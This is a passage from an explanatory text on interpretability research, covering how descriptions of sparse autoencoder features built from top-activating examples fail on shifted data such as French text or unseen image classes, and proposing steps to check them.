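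The rule for the "b" feature had an F1 score of 0.93 on fragments not used to write it, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. F1 combines precision (the share of selected items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are selected). The feature also fired on fragments such as "getBean" and "listBox", which have a "b" in the middle.

The held-out sample contained a fixed number of fragments that activate the feature and a fixed number that do not, but in the vocabulary the second kind is far more common. A rule that correctly classifies 93 per cent of each kind has an F1 of 0.93 on an equal mix. If only one fragment in 20 activates the feature, the same rule has an F1 of about 0.57, because false positives outnumber true positives. Any test that uses equal numbers of top images and random images has this problem.

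### When the text changes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested features on text that differed from the text used to select them. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a language model's activations. One kind used logistic regression on a layer's raw activations, and the other used several sparse autoencoder features at once.

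They then changed the test text for eight tasks without changing the question. They put three tasks into another language, replaced historical figures with altered names or cartoon characters in three, and used existing sets of harder grammar and logic examples for two. With 300 shifted examples per task, the probes built on features often did worse than logistic regression. In those cases, the layer still held information that was missing from the selected features.

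The researchers thought performance might have dropped because the probe relied on features that only happened to accompany the concept in the training text, or because the right features themselves failed on the new text. To test the first explanation on three tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised performance on two of the tasks, but by much less than the shift had lowered it.

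The second explanation fits one task very well, which was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The top-ranked feature had the description "mentions of living rooms". On English text, its AUC was 0.99, meaning that a random sentence with the phrase activated the feature more than a random sentence without the phrase 99 per cent of the time. On French text, the AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded more to the English phrase than to any translation, and not at all to the French one.

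The description was correct for the examples it was based on, but it omitted that they were all in English. A writer who sees only English examples has no reason to mention the language, just as someone who sees only colour photographs of huskies would write "huskies", not "huskies in colour photographs".

Top examples can also produce a description that is wrong from the start. Another feature was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989. The mistake was clear because the task had a known answer. Studying the same top examples for longer might not have revealed it.

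### When an image model meets a new class

Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv3's representations of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, then trained others without one of those classes, the tench (a freshwater fish). In both sets of autoencoders, they measured how well tench photographs were picked out by single features and by combinations in which every feature had to fire.

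| Autoencoder | F1 for tench, trained with tench | F1 for tench, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K, which limits how many features can fire at once | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU, in which each feature fires independently | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A single Top-K feature reached 0.98 when the training data included tench. Without tench in the training data, no feature was dedicated to it, but a combination of features learned from the other nine classes still found many of the tench photographs. For the ReLU autoencoder, 94 per cent of the photographs selected this way showed tench, and they made up 61 per cent of all the tench photographs.

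Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that features can combine to represent something new. It also suggests that descriptions based on training images may not hold for new classes. Every feature in the ReLU combination must have fired on at least 61 per cent of the tench photographs, yet the training images included no tench. If a feature's description named one of the other nine classes, such as chain saws, it would wrongly imply that the feature does not fire on tench. A description of a visual property that tench share with that class might still hold, but the researchers did not write or test descriptions in this experiment.

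The experiment removed only one class, tench, which was the easiest of the ten to separate from the rest in DINOv3's representation. The researchers removed it only from the autoencoder's training data, so the experiment does not show what happens when the input is unfamiliar to the image model itself.

They also tested whether features could be made not to activate on unfamiliar inputs. They generated artificial points outside the region that real photographs occupy and chose feature combinations that excluded them. When a fifth of the test points were artificial, only 2.2 per cent of those fell inside the region chosen for a concept. But as they gave the artificial points more weight, errors on real photographs rose from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K autoencoders. They caution that random points may be easier to exclude than inputs close to a real concept. If a feature is described as "huskies",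 its failure to activate on random noise is therefore much weaker evidence for that description than its failure to activate on wolves.

The follow-up experiment in *Beyond Top Activations* comes closer to testing whether image descriptions carry over to another dataset. For each class in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene collection Places365, the researchers chose the unit in the ImageNet classifier whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activation picked out images of that class. Average AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 across four description methods. Linear Explanations did best on all three datasets, though on Places365 it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726.

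So the descriptions kept some value on new image collections, but a unit chosen this way would still rank a random image without the class above a random image with the class at least a fifth of the time. Part of that error may arise because the network has no suitable unit for some classes, which better descriptions could not fix.

### Do features with a single meaning escape the problem?

If sparse autoencoder features each have a single meaning, top examples should describe them better than they describe ordinary units, because there would be no second theme to miss below the top nine. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly suggest that the language-model methods that did poorly on ordinary units might do better on sparse autoencoder features.

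The text results partly support them. With an average sensitivity of 0.85 or more, most features that passed the filters respond to most new passages like their examples. But the living-room feature arguably has a single meaning, the English phrase, and its description still failed in French. A single meaning ensures that the top examples share one theme, but the person writing the description also needs examples just outside that theme to tell how far it extends.

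In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of features in 27 combinations of autoencoder type, image model and dataset. They cut each image into a grid of 16 patches and had one model caption every patch. A language model read the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict the activations in ten other images, five from the feature's top images and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

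The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one combination, the average fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the scores reflect what is in the patches. In a study with 16 people and two features, the language model's scores on individual images correlated with people's scores at 0.62, but that estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

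The features' correlation of 0.43 does not show that they are easier to describe than ordinary units, which had correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, because the tests are too different. Half of the test images for the features came from the top of the range, where descriptions work best, and the scores are for patches rather than whole images. On the other hand, generic captions may have made some good features look bad.

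Chiaburu and colleagues also computed the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another. Across the 27 combinations, it did not clearly correlate with the description score, as it should if having a single meaning made features easier to describe from their top images. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which select features one after another, had the lowest monosemanticity score in all nine pairings of image model and dataset, but the highest description score in six of them.

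This counts against the reply, but not decisively, because it compares averages for whole autoencoders, not individual features. The comparison also depends on two imperfect measures. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that scores of this kind make it hard to separate the quality of a feature from that of the process used to describe and test it. A low score could result from a confusing feature, a poor description or a weak predictor.

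The reply is therefore reasonable for familiar text but unproven for images. A fair test would evaluate ordinary units and sparse autoencoder features from the same layer in the same way, across their full range of activations, and then repeat the evaluation on out-of-distribution images.

### How to check a description before relying on it

Five steps would catch most of the errors above. They differ greatly in cost, and the cheapest are worth taking for every feature.

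It helps to search several datasets and keep a separate list of top images for each, because a feature's description can change with the dataset and a merged list may show images from only one. Running a network the size of ResNet-50 over another 50,000 images takes minutes on a graphics card, so most of the extra time goes to people reading the added lists. They can save some of that time by starting with features whose automatic labels differ between datasets.

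A description that fits the top nine images may fail for most of the others that activate the feature, so it helps to show samples from across the activation range. One display could include nine images from each of five equal bands between zero and the maximum, plus nine that do not activate the feature. The bands should divide the activation scale rather than the ranking, because most images barely activate the feature. This means looking at 54 images instead of nine, but the extra effort seems worthwhile because photographs with low activations improved predictions in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

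The activation scale should be reported, because without it readers can mistake a weak response for a strong one. Adding the numbers takes almost no extra work, since the search has already computed them.

**Testing the description on shifted data that was not used to write it** is the only step that would have caught the living-room error, and it takes the most work. The researcher should settle the wording first, then collect inputs of the kind the network will receive in use. Some should fit the description and others narrowly miss it, such as wolves for "huskies". If the feature fires on all of 60 independently collected images that fit, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that its sensitivity on that kind of data is at least 95 per cent.

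At the crowdsourced study's rates, three people could check the content of 60 such images and 60 near misses for $1.44, though finding the images will usually cost more. Checking alone would cost $14,400 for 10,000 features, so it makes sense to test a random sample of features to estimate the overall error rate, and then any feature on which a decision depends. SigLIP can replace the raters at little cost, and its error on ImageNet was only about 15 per cent higher than the human study's. It may be much less accurate on thermal images or drawings, where the test matters most.

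Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity separately, and estimate precision at the rate the concept occurs in practice. If the description fails, they can narrow it, for example to "the English phrase 'living room'", but then they have to test the new wording on fresh examples.

Only intervening on a feature can show whether the network uses it, since the other steps test what activates it. Each intervention requires at least one more partial run of the network per image and feature, and the researcher has to choose how large a change to make. The effect needs to be compared with that of an equally large change along a random direction, because Korznikov and colleagues got similar results from nearly random features and trained ones. The measurement should also include shifted images, since a feature that affects decisions on photographs may not do so on drawings.

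Someone investigating a particular decision should start with this last step, because testing only the features that influence the decision keeps the work on shifted data manageable.
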